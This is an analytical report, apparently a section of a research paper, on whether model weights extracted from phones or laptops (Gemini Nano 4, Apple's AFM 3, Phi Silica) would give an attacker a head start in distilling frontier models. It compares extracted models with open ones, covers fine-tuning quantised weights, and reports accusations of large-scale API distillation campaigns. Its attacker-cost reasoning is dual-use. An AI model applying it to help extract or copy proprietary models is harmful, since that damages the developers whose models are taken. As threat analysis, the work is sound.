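*Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026), a post by a Google vice-president, calls the company's open Gemma 4 the "base model" for Gemini Nano 4, the current generation. *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (9to5Google, 2026) reports that Google based Nano 4 Fast on Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full on Gemma 4 E4B.

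Nano 4 has since shipped. In *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, Li names four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables as the first phones to carry it. *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (Android Authority, 28 August 2026) lists the same seven. Copying the model from one of these Samsung foldables would therefore yield a Google student model. Samsung also has its own language models, called Gauss, but has published little about how it trained them.

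The "E" in the Gemma names stands for "effective". *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google's Gemma Team, counts 2.3 billion effective parameters in E2B out of about 5 billion in total, and 4.5 billion in E4B out of about 8 billion. Most of the rest are per-layer embeddings, tables of numbers in which the model looks up each token. A phone needs only a few rows of these tables at a time, so they take up little working memory.

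Google released the Gemma 4 weights under Apache 2.0, which allows people to modify the models and use them commercially. The download includes both the original weights and versions compressed for phones, so an attacker who wants to train E2B or E4B does not need to extract either model from a device.

### What Google changed in Nano 4

An extracted Nano 4 would be worth having only for its differences from Gemma 4. If $w_G$ stands for the matching Gemma weights and $\delta$ for Google's private changes to them, the advantage defined earlier has a limit:

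$$A(N, C) \;\le\; S(w_G + \delta, N, C) - S(w_G, N, C)$$

This holds because Gemma 4 is one of the open models the attacker can choose. If $\delta$ is zero, the attacker can gain nothing from extraction.

Google has not published a full account of $\delta$. In its announcement for developers, it promises that Nano 4 will bring "additional performance optimizations" and that code written for Gemma 4 will work on it automatically. McCullough describes a model that is optimised for "performance and quality" on Android, runs up to four times as fast as the previous version and uses up to 60% less battery.

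Most of that sounds like engineering for phone chips, which would be useless to someone training on a server. If the optimisations include rounding the weights further, the extracted copy would be a slightly worse starting model than the download. The word "quality" could also refer to extra training. Google may have tuned Nano 4 for phone features such as summarising messages or cleaning up dictated text. That tuning would help somewhat if an attacker wanted those features, but it would do little for someone trying to copy a frontier model's programming or mathematics.

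The attacker would benefit most if Google had given Nano 4 another round of distillation from a recent Gemini model, but Google has not announced doing so. Even then, the attacker would have to compare the improved Nano 4 with a larger Gemma, which they could just download. The scores below are percentages from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The 26B model activates only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, and all the Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

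| Model | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.0 | 37.5 | 44.0 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.4 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.2 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.6 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.2 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.6 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 42.4 |

An extracted Nano 4 Full would match the open 12B model as a starting point only if private training had added 35 points on AIME and 20 on each of the programming and science tests. Google is very unlikely to have improved a phone model that much without mentioning it. An attacker with a server can also use a model larger than 12B, since the s1 model was slightly larger than the biggest Gemma 4 and took under half an hour to fine-tune.

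The 31B Gemma model already does well in conversation. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, it had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, against 1508 for Claude Fable 5, the top closed model. Under the usual rating formula, that gap means people would prefer Gemma's answer about 42% of the time. Arena votes are a weak test of hard skills, but they suggest that a head start in tone and presentation would be worth little, since a free model is already close to the frontier in both.

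The last row of the table shows how quickly a shipped student can fall behind. Gemma 4 E2B came out about a year after Gemma 3 27B, which was released in March 2025. E2B has roughly a tenth as many effective parameters but scores higher on mathematics and programming. Some of the improvement comes from its reasoning mode, which Gemma 3 lacked. Gemma 3 27B still leads by 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge.

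### An open model that may itself be a Gemini student

Gemma may openly offer the main attraction of an extracted student, which is information from the teacher's logits.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not mention distillation, but it describes both pretraining and the later instruction training as similar to Gemma 3's, and the 2025 Gemma 3 report describes distillation in both phases. In pretraining, Google sampled 256 entries from the teacher's vocabulary for each token of training text, choosing likely tokens more often, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on those entries. For instruction training, Google used a large instruction-following teacher. It did not name either teacher.

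If Google used the same recipe for Gemma 4, E2B and E4B were trained on far more of a teacher's distribution than any API returns. An API that returns the top 20 alternatives gives less than a tenth as many entries per token as that recipe uses. Android Authority (2026) describes E2B and E4B as "distilled down" to their sizes, though the phrase may loosely mean "made smaller".

A "similar" pretraining recipe might no longer include distillation, and any teacher Google used internally might not be a model it sells. Both doubts also apply to Nano 4, because Google made it from the same weights.

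According to the same report, Gemma 4 also uses Gemini 2.5's tokeniser, which has about 262,000 entries. An extracted Nano would therefore have no advantage over the downloadable Gemma 4 in matching any token probabilities that Google's API returns.

There is no sign that Gemma 4's weights came from a Gemini model. Google lists a separate pretraining setup for each size, with 4,096 chips for E2B and 6,144 for E4B. E2B has 35 layers and E4B has 42, and their attention patterns differ, so E2B is evidently not just the first 35 layers of E4B. If the weights did not come from Gemini, the guarantee from subliminal learning would not apply to Gemini and Nano 4. Google could have reused some Gemini weights without saying so, but the free Gemma 4 download would also provide any benefit from that.

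### Apple's third generation

Apple's device models are more interesting for this purpose because they have no open equivalent. In June 2026, Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3), which includes two models that run on devices and three that run on servers.

AFM 3 Core is a conventional dense model with 3 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, and runs only on Apple's more capable devices.

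Core Advanced stores its 20 billion parameters in flash, the kind of memory that holds a phone's photos and apps, because keeping them all in working memory would leave little room for anything else. A small block reads the prompt and selects experts, which are groups of weights within the model's layers. The device loads these and combines them with weights that are always active, and the model then works like an ordinary small model. It selects a new set of experts only from time to time as it generates text, because selecting them for every token, as most other mixture-of-experts models do, would mean moving weights out of flash far too often.

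Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, so it could store more facts than the usual phone model. If any student model shipped today gives an attacker a real advantage, it is probably this one. The size of that advantage depends on how the model is related to two possible teachers, Google's Gemini and Apple's own server models.

### Gemini as Apple's teacher

Apple's research page describes the whole family as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and does not mention distillation. The clearest statement came from Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, at a briefing for journalists. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), he said that Apple trained the models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". He was describing four of the five models, including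 both on-device ones.

Apple's own account describes distillation, although that term comes from the press. AppleInsider described the process as "distillation and training, not full replacement". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the models were distilled from unspecified Gemini models.

Neither company has said whether the "outputs" Apple received were only finished text. If they were, Apple did roughly what an API attacker would do, but with permission and a larger budget. The extracted student would then already be trained on Gemini answers that the attacker would otherwise have to buy, and its advantage over an open model could not be worth much more than the cost of equally useful answers. But Google might have given Apple things it does not sell, such as token probabilities or complete reasoning traces, and then the student's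 weights could hold information that the attacker has no other way to get.

It is also unclear whether an API customer can query the same teacher. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, telling reporters that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers". He was talking about which models answer users' requests, so his statement neither rules out nor confirms that Apple trained on answers from a public Gemini model. Even if it did, Google may have since replaced that model in the API with a newer one.

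### Whether Apple's models contain Gemini's weights

Apple's models could have learned from Gemini's answers and still have entirely separate weights, but a few clues suggest a closer relationship. When Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026, they said that Apple would base its next models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Macworld's Jason Cross, quoted by longform.social, took the June announcement to mean that Apple "started with Gemini's foundation models" and then rebuilt and retrained them. That was his guess, and it conflicts with the simpler reading of Subramanya's remark, that Apple trained its own models and used Gemini to refine them.

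Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested Core Advanced on a Mac. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he opened no model files. Instead, he measured the model's storage reads, memory use, power use and token counts, and examined its answers. He concluded that its tokeniser has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3's, and that this is the only part of Google's contribution an outsider can measure.

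Apple's 2025 models had a smaller vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, so the company seems to have switched vocabularies. It would not have needed to switch just to train on Gemini's text. Switching makes more sense if Apple wanted to match Gemini's probabilities token by token, or if it started from weights Google had already trained with the new vocabulary. But Apple may have adopted Gemma's tokeniser only because it is free to download and covers many languages. The finding makes a close technical link somewhat more likely, but doesn't show which kind.

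Even if Apple started from Google's weights, those weights may not have come from a frontier model. A 3-billion-parameter model can't contain all the weights of a far larger one. Google might have supplied a small model, or the two companies might have pruned a bigger one, and Apple then trained the result extensively. The theory of subliminal learning guarantees little for a student that has moved so far from its teacher.

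### Apple's servers as the teacher

Apple's server models may be more closely related to its device models. Apple says all the third-generation models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them for different designs and uses. The most literal reading is that Apple trained one set of weights and adapted it into every model.

Apple may well be using the phrase more loosely, perhaps to mean only that the models share training data and an early recipe. The family includes a dense 3-billion-parameter model, a sparse 20-billion-parameter model, a server model with several parallel tracks of layers, and an image generator. Developers can convert weights from one design to another by pruning or by copying layers into experts, but doing so for all of these models would be very difficult.

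Apple reused weights between teacher and student in earlier models. Covebase's *Apple Foundation Models*, an unsigned summary of Apple's reports, says that Apple pruned its 2024 device model from one with 6.4 billion parameters, and grew the 2025 model's teacher, a mixture of experts, from a model of about 3 billion. The method used for the teacher, sparse upcycling, copies some layers of a trained small model several times and then trains the copies to specialise. If the 2025 student also started from that small model, it shares an ancestor with its teacher, which is the most favourable case for an attacker.

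The attacker could not query either of these related models, though, because both were internal models that Apple made to train the device model. The 2025 server model was a separate network that Apple trained from scratch. For the latest generation, nobody outside Apple knows whether the company again used an internal teacher, one of the models now on its servers, or only Gemini's outputs.

The 2024 model also shows that a developer with access to a teacher's logits may not use all of them. Apple's report of that year describes training on a blend of the real next token and the teacher's most likely one, with 90% of the weight on the teacher's. In the example about Australian cities, the student would have learned that the teacher ranked Sydney first, but nothing about the relative probabilities of Melbourne and Canberra. An extracted copy of that model would hold much less of the information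 that makes a shipped student attractive in theory.

App developers can send requests to Apple's server models, so an attacker could in principle collect answers from them. But the attacker would have little reason to do so unless they believed that shared ancestry made Apple's answers much easier to learn from. Subramanya described the best server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, as similar in quality to Gemini's frontier models, and Google sells access to Gemini to anyone.

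### How Apple's device models compare with open ones

The best published comparison covers the previous generation. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) introduces a device model of about 3 billion parameters. It scored about 68% on MMLU, against 66% for Qwen2.5-3B and 75% for Qwen3-4B. The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders* summarizes Apple's tests similarly, placing the device model slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-3B and close to the 4-billion-parameter models from Qwen and Google. Qwen3-4B is a third larger, which matters on a phone but not on a server. An attacker in mid-2025 could therefore already download a better small model than the one Apple shipped.

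Apple has published comparisons of AFM 3 only with its own earlier models. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%, and had no preference on the rest. This is a clear improvement, but the results can't be used to score AFM 3 Core against Qwen or Gemma. Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks for later in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out. Simon noted that, as of 25 October, Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced either.

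In a preliminary comparison, Simon ran Apple's Core Advanced and open models on the same MacBook Pro. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model finished last of four but used about a third as much energy as the best open build. Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models together held 2.0 GiB of memory, while a comparable open model held about 15 GiB.

Twenty problems are far too few for a ranking, and further training could probably improve the model's mathematics a lot. But Apple's developer guide also advises app makers against using the device model for basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning. These are among the skills people most want to copy from frontier models, and the extracted student seems to have no head start in them. Its strengths are low memory and energy use, which come from a design suited to phones and laptops and would save an attacker little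 on a server.

A large store of facts might be a better reason to start from Core Advanced, since Tang and Yang's experiments suggest that an attacker has to teach a model many facts one at a time. But Apple has not shown that Core Advanced has such a store. Apple wrote in its 2025 report that the model's predecessor was not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge, and the company's new system gets current facts from a separate online service.

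The open models closest in size to Core Advanced are also sparse. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has a similar number of active parameters and about a quarter more parameters in total. It scores 88.3% on AIME 2026 and 82.6% on MMLU-Pro, and anyone can fine-tune it with standard software. Until Apple publishes comparable scores, it is sensible to assume that Gemma is the better starting point for reasoning tasks.

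### Phi Silica

Microsoft ships a small model called Phi Silica with Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor. Microsoft gave its size as 3.3 billion parameters in May 2024. That December, it described the model as a derivative of Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and is free to download under the permissive MIT licence.

As with Nano 4, a copy of Phi Silica can beat its open parent, Phi-3.5-mini, only through whatever Microsoft changed for Windows, and much of that work went into making the model run quickly on the new processors. Phi-3.5-mini is also old by 2026, so an attacker choosing a small starting model today would more likely take a recent Qwen or Gemma.

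Phi Silica does have a link to a frontier teacher, GPT-4. Microsoft's 2024 report on Phi-4 states that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4's capabilities, mainly by training on text GPT-4 had generated. Phi-3.5-mini is one of those earlier models, so an attacker can download a student of an OpenAI model for free. However, GPT-4 is several generations behind the models OpenAI now sells, and there is no reason to think Phi shares any weights with it.

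### gpt-oss as an open model from a closed developer

An attacker who wants to copy OpenAI's current models can also start from OpenAI's open ones. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. The smaller model has about 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active for each token, so it is very close to Core Advanced in both total and active parameters.

OpenAI said it trained the gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning and techniques informed by its most advanced internal systems, including o3. It did not say whether it distilled the models from those systems or whether they share any weights. Even so, gpt-oss has much of what an attacker might want from an extracted student. It comes from the same developer as the API model, uses a tokeniser closely related to GPT-4o's and o4-mini's, and already reasons at length before answering, in traces that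 anyone can read.

The models that are shipped limit the cases in which an extracted student could matter. OpenAI and Anthropic are not publicly known to ship language models inside phones or laptops, so an attacker who wants to imitate GPT or Claude has no recent student of theirs to extract. An attacker who wants to imitate Gemini could try Nano 4 or Apple's models. Nano 4 is very similar to a model that anyone can download for free. Apple's models may contain something that open models lack, but nobody has shown that they do.

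The table lists the shipped models that have an open sibling first.

| Shipped model | Open sibling | Is an open model of similar size as good? | Weights shared with the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Full | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Yes, unless Google's private changes matter | No sign of it |
| Phi Silica | Phi-3.5-mini | Yes, and newer models are probably better | Very unlikely with GPT-4 |
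| First Gemini Nano models | None | Yes, from April 2024 for the larger version | No sign of it |
| Apple's 2025 device model | None | Yes, if 4 billion parameters counts as similar | Plausible, but with an internal teacher that nobody outside can query |
| AFM 3 Core | None | Unknown; probably yes | Plausible with Apple's server models; unknown with Gemini |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | None | Probably yes for reasoning; unknown for facts | Plausible with Apple's server models; unknown with Gemini |

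## Whether an extracted file can be trained further

Developers who release an open model usually want people to train it further. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, for example, names standard programs for fine-tuning the released weights. The file inside a phone, by contrast, only has to run on that phone. Its developer has normally rounded the weights to a few bits each and withheld the unrounded originals. The developer also keeps the training code and the raw pretrained checkpoint, the model before it learned to follow instructions. It may publish little about the network's layout or the prompt format used in training, and it gives nobody a licence to modify the weights.

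An attacker doesn't need all of these things. The s1 paper fine-tuned a model that already followed instructions, so the raw checkpoint is not essential. Missing documentation is a more serious problem because mistakes can go unnoticed. With one wrong setting or a slightly wrong prompt format, a model may still write fluent text, but of lower quality than it should, and fine-tuning would then start from a damaged model.

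The lack of a licence for the extracted file won't deter someone who is already breaking an API's terms, but it limits what they can do with the fine-tuned model. If they sold or published it, the developer could probably recognise its own model, because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. The Apache 2.0 licence on Gemma 4 and gpt-oss allows people to sell or publish fine-tuned versions.

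### What rounding does to the weights

Quantisation stores each weight in a small number of bits. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, which divides the weights into blocks, stores one scale per block and rounds each weight to the nearest of a fixed set of levels (16 levels for four bits).

Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.08 and 0.08 and the levels are evenly spaced. Sixteen levels have 15 gaps between them, so the step is

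$$\frac{0.08-(-0.08)}{15} \approx 0.0107$$

and the largest rounding error is half of that, about 0.0053. For a weight of 0.0300, the nearest levels are 0.0267 and 0.0373, so the file stores 0.0267. Converting the file to a 32-bit format later adds digits but does not bring back the missing 0.0033.

One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If a weight of 0.8 stretched the range to ±0.8, every weight between −0.08 and 0.08 would become either −0.053 or 0.053. Dettmers and colleagues therefore use blocks of only 64 weights. They also place the levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

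Each fine-tuning update changes a weight by much less than one quantisation step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, an optimiser such as Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 per update. The weight stored as 0.0267 would have to rise by 0.0053 before it rounded to the next level, which would take more than 500 updates in the same direction. Rounding after every update would therefore cancel all the training. Rounding once at the end would cancel it for every weight that had moved by less than half a quantisation step.

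QLoRA avoids the problem by leaving the rounded weights alone and training small extra matrices beside them, called adapters. If $X$ is the input to a layer and $W$ its rounded weights, the output becomes

$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

where $s$ is a constant and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the adapter's two matrices, kept at 16 bits. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, $W$ contains about 4.2 million weights. If $L_1$ is 2,048 by 8 and $L_2$ is 8 by 2,048, the adapter has about 33,000, which is less than 1% as many. A change of 0.0005 is now stored in the adapter, and nothing rounds it away.

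Dettmers and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, among other data. An OpenAI model wrote those examples, so training on them distilled API output into a 4-bit starting model. The scores below are MMLU percentages.

| LLaMA model | No fine-tuning | Alpaca data, 16-bit weights | Alpaca data, 4-bit weights with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.1 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| 13B | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.5 |
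| 33B | 57.8 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Rounding made no clear difference at any size. But training on Alpaca's examples barely changed most of these scores, so the test measures how well a model keeps old knowledge more than how well it learns from new data. Training on FLAN v2, a collection of tasks, raised the 7B model's score by about 10 points, and the 4-bit version scored 1.1 points lower than the 16-bit one.

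QLoRA also makes open models more attractive. It cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65B model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, and Dettmers and colleagues used it to train a 33B model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card in less than 12 hours. An attacker with only one such card can therefore start from an open model about ten times the size of a typical phone model.

### More recent results at four bits

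In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) fine-tuned three small models, about the size that companies put on phones, on about 7,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved.

| Version of the model | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, not fine-tuned | 37.5 | 36.3 | 56.9 |
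| 4-bit, not fine-tuned | 27.1 | 25.9 | 49.1 |
| 16-bit, fine-tuned | 39.7 | 38.9 | 67.1 |
| 4-bit, fine-tuned with a 16-bit adapter | 39.6 | 38.2 | 65.1 |
| The same adapter merged into the weights, then rounded to 4 bits | 26.5 | 24.8 | 49.1 |

Before fine-tuning, rounding lowered the models' scores by 8 to 10 points. After fine-tuning with an adapter, the 4-bit versions scored at most 2 points below the 16-bit ones. Merging the adapter and rounding again returned all three models to roughly their scores before fine-tuning, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The drop was larger on a task that involved turning spoken-style commands into structured data, where the 1B Llama got 63.4% of commands entirely right with its adapter and none after merging and rounding.

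An attacker with a server does not need to merge and round, so the relevant penalty is the one of up to 2 points. That penalty is small, but it could cancel the advantage of starting with the teacher's own layers, which was also about 2 points at most in the experiments on multilingual models described earlier.

The 4-bit versions did worse on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with a baseline's. The judge preferred the fine-tuned 16-bit Qwen's answers 88.3% of the time, but the 4-bit Qwen's with an adapter only 54.9%. For the 3B Llama, the figures were 78.6% and 68.3%. A model rounded to 4 bits can still score higher, since a training method that Wu and colleagues propose started from 4-bit weights and took Qwen to 83.1%. They ran the adapter tests as a comparison for that method, so a more careful adapter run might have done better.

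The amount of training data mattered much more than the number of bits. The 16-bit 1B Llama solved 38.9% of the problems when trained on 7,000 examples and 55.9% when trained on 167,000. The 4-bit version trained with the new method scored 2.7 points higher than the 16-bit model on the small dataset and 1.4 points lower on the large one.

### Two bits and training for low precision

Some shipped students store their weights even more coarsely. Apple's 2025 device model uses 2 bits per weight, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Google's mobile format for Gemma 4 uses 2 bits for the parts that generate tokens and more bits for what Google calls the core reasoning layers. Two bits allow only four levels, so across the range from −0.08 to 0.08, the step would be 0.053 and the largest rounding error 0.027, five times as large as with 4 bits.

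Adapters are less able to correct errors of that size. *LowRA* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how well LLaMA-7B predicts Wikipedia text, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. One established adapter method reached 5.26 with 4-bit weights and 8.63 with 2-bit weights.

An attacker may also be unable to use the best methods for 2-bit models. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CLoQ*, report their largest gains at 2 bits, but their method chooses the adapter's initial values to bring the rounded model as close as possible to the original, so it requires the original model. The method in *LowRA* also starts from full-precision weights. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) describes other methods, including QLoRA, that need only the rounded weights during fine-tuning.

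However, these 2-bit experiments used ordinary models that researchers rounded after training. Apple used quantisation-aware training for its third-generation models, as Google did for the compressed Gemma 4 models. The developer simulates the rounding during training, so the weights adjust to work well once rounded. The file on the device then contains the values the developer optimised, so an attacker has much less damage to repair.

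Very little research seems to have measured how well models of this kind take further training. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) found that adapters with one bit per parameter and a learned scale for each layer matched QLoRA's average score at every size of Qwen2.5. But its conclusion leaves models built for very low precision from the start to future work.

Apple's own practice suggests that adapters can work on a 2-bit model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that let app developers train adapters for the 2025 device model on pairs of prompts and responses. Whatever precision the toolkit used during training, the finished adapters had to run on the compressed model in people's devices. The page gives no test scores. Apple recommended 100 to 1,000 examples for basic tasks and at least 5,000 for complex ones. It also suggested training an adapter to replicate what an app's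 fine-tuned server model could do, which is a form of distillation. Members of Apple's developer programme could do this without extracting anything, subject to Apple's terms.

Google also specialises Chrome's Gemini Nano model with small adapters for some features, such as proofreading, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. Shipped students can evidently learn narrow tasks this way. Learning to reason like a frontier model is much harder, and neither company's documentation covers anything like it.

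### The Gemini Nano copies

People have tried to reuse an extracted student in at least one publicly documented case. In 2024, hobbyists converted copies of Gemini Nano from Chrome to standard formats and shared them online. This case illustrates the problem of silent mistakes. QuietImpostor, who published a second version, wrote that the conversion code for the first had been "heavily bugged". A later poster in *Oh man*, a discussion thread that BoscoTheDog started, said the second version was broken too.

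In the same thread, one commenter called the result "fake FP32", meaning a 4-bit model disguised as a 32-bit one. Another replied that it was not fake, because the weights really were 32-bit. The 32-bit format would let small training updates accumulate, but the first commenter was right that it could not restore the precision lost earlier.

Nobody appears to have published measured results from fine-tuning these copies or any other extracted student. The legal position of the copies is unclear. The page for another copy, *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary*, lists the licence as unknown.

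The hobbyists' difficulties do not prove that an extracted student is hard to use, because the hobbyists were working in their spare time and a well-funded company could assign experienced engineers.

### Small models with very long pretraining

A developer who can't make a phone model larger can still train it on more text. This improves the model as shipped but may make it a worse starting point for further training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this with OLMo-1B, an open model whose developer published copies saved at many stages of pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the same instruction data, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy.

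Before fine-tuning, the copies kept improving with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy with half as much pretraining.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and past a certain point this added fragility outweighed the improvement from more pretraining. Quantisation also disturbs the weights, by rounding them, so it might do more harm to a student with very long pretraining, unless its developer trained it for low precision.

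Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. As the rate falls, the model settles at weights where changes raise its loss steeply, so an update of a given size does more harm. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) partly supports the main finding, since longer pretraining could also make OLMo less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

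This handicap probably affects open models just as much. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the 1B model. If this ratio determines the effect, many open models are at risk. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The Qwen team reported 36 trillion for the Qwen3 family, which would be about 9,000 per parameter for the 4B model. If so, Apple's and Google's phone models would be worse off only if they were trained on even more tokens per parameter. Still, an attacker can try several open models and keep the one that fine-tunes best, but has no such choice with an extracted student.

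Careful fine-tuning can also reduce the damage. Rofin and colleagues tested four open models with about a billion parameters each, including Gemma 3, and found that lower learning rates preserved more general ability for the same progress on the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data reduced the damage in OLMo-1B. An attacker wouldn't have the text that Apple or Google used, but the developers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen don't publish theirs either, so the attacker would have to substitute other general text whether they started from an extracted model or one of these open ones.

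### Unusual designs and missing tools

Standard training software supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen, often from the day of release. It does not support AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, in which a small block picks the experts to load for each prompt.

This design complicates training. An expert learns only from prompts for which the block selects it, so new data could improve some experts and leave others unchanged. Ordinary gradient methods cannot directly adjust the choice of experts, because each expert is either selected or not. Apple also varies the number of active parameters by use case, so training that helps at one setting may not help at the others.

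All of this is possible, since Apple trained the model and its researchers developed the underlying technique. A skilled team might also benefit somewhat from training only the weights that are active for every prompt. But the team would have to write and debug its own software without Apple's code or published test scores to check the result against.

Apple has also withdrawn the official alternative, its adapter toolkit, which does not work with the 2026 versions of its operating systems. According to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the company no longer supports adapters on those versions. In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer calls the toolkit deprecated and directs developers to a newer framework, Core AI.

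Gemini Nano 4 should take much less work to train further than Apple's model, because the software for its open counterpart, Gemma 4, is public.

In the invented curves from the theory section, a head start saved at most 5,500 teacher answers, worth $550 to $2,750. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 5 to 28 hours of an engineer's work. Getting an undocumented 20-billion-parameter model to train correctly would probably take longer, so the attacker would lose money unless the extracted student saved far more queries than in that example or reached a level that open models could not.

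## Reported distillation campaigns and the starting models behind them

Whether extraction is worth that much engineering depends on what else the attacker could start from. The best-known accused attackers are Chinese AI companies, which American developers and government agencies say have trained models on text from Claude, GPT and Gemini. These companies have far more starting models to choose from than a lone attacker, because they pretrain their own large models.

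### Accusations and replies

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI каже, що китайська DeepSeek незаконно використала її ШІ-моделі* (2025), OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models against its terms of use, but gave no specifics. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly blocked several accounts linked to DeepSeek the year before. DeepSeek had not replied by the time the article was published, during the Chinese New Year holiday. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, said it would not surprise him if the claim were true, since many start-ups and universities train on the outputs of commercial models.

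DeepSeek gave its fullest answer that September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said the pretraining data for V3, the large model R1 was built on, came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not added such text on purpose.

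One result in the paper supports the denial. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by rewarding V3 for correct answers, with no example solutions to copy, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from about 16% to over 70%. So R1 could have gained most of its mathematical ability without anyone else's reasoning traces. But the denial covers only OpenAI's reasoning examples and only R1, so it doesn't address whether DeepSeek used text from other companies' models, or used OpenAI's text in later models.

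OpenAI repeated its accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, partly through third-party services that hid where requests came from. Just Security also reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access those models. The day after the memo, Google disclosed that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini.

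*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 23 February, gave the first detailed counts. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models) for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and sometimes on what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It said that it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

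In an April White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, described coordinated distillation campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The broadest accusations followed in September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

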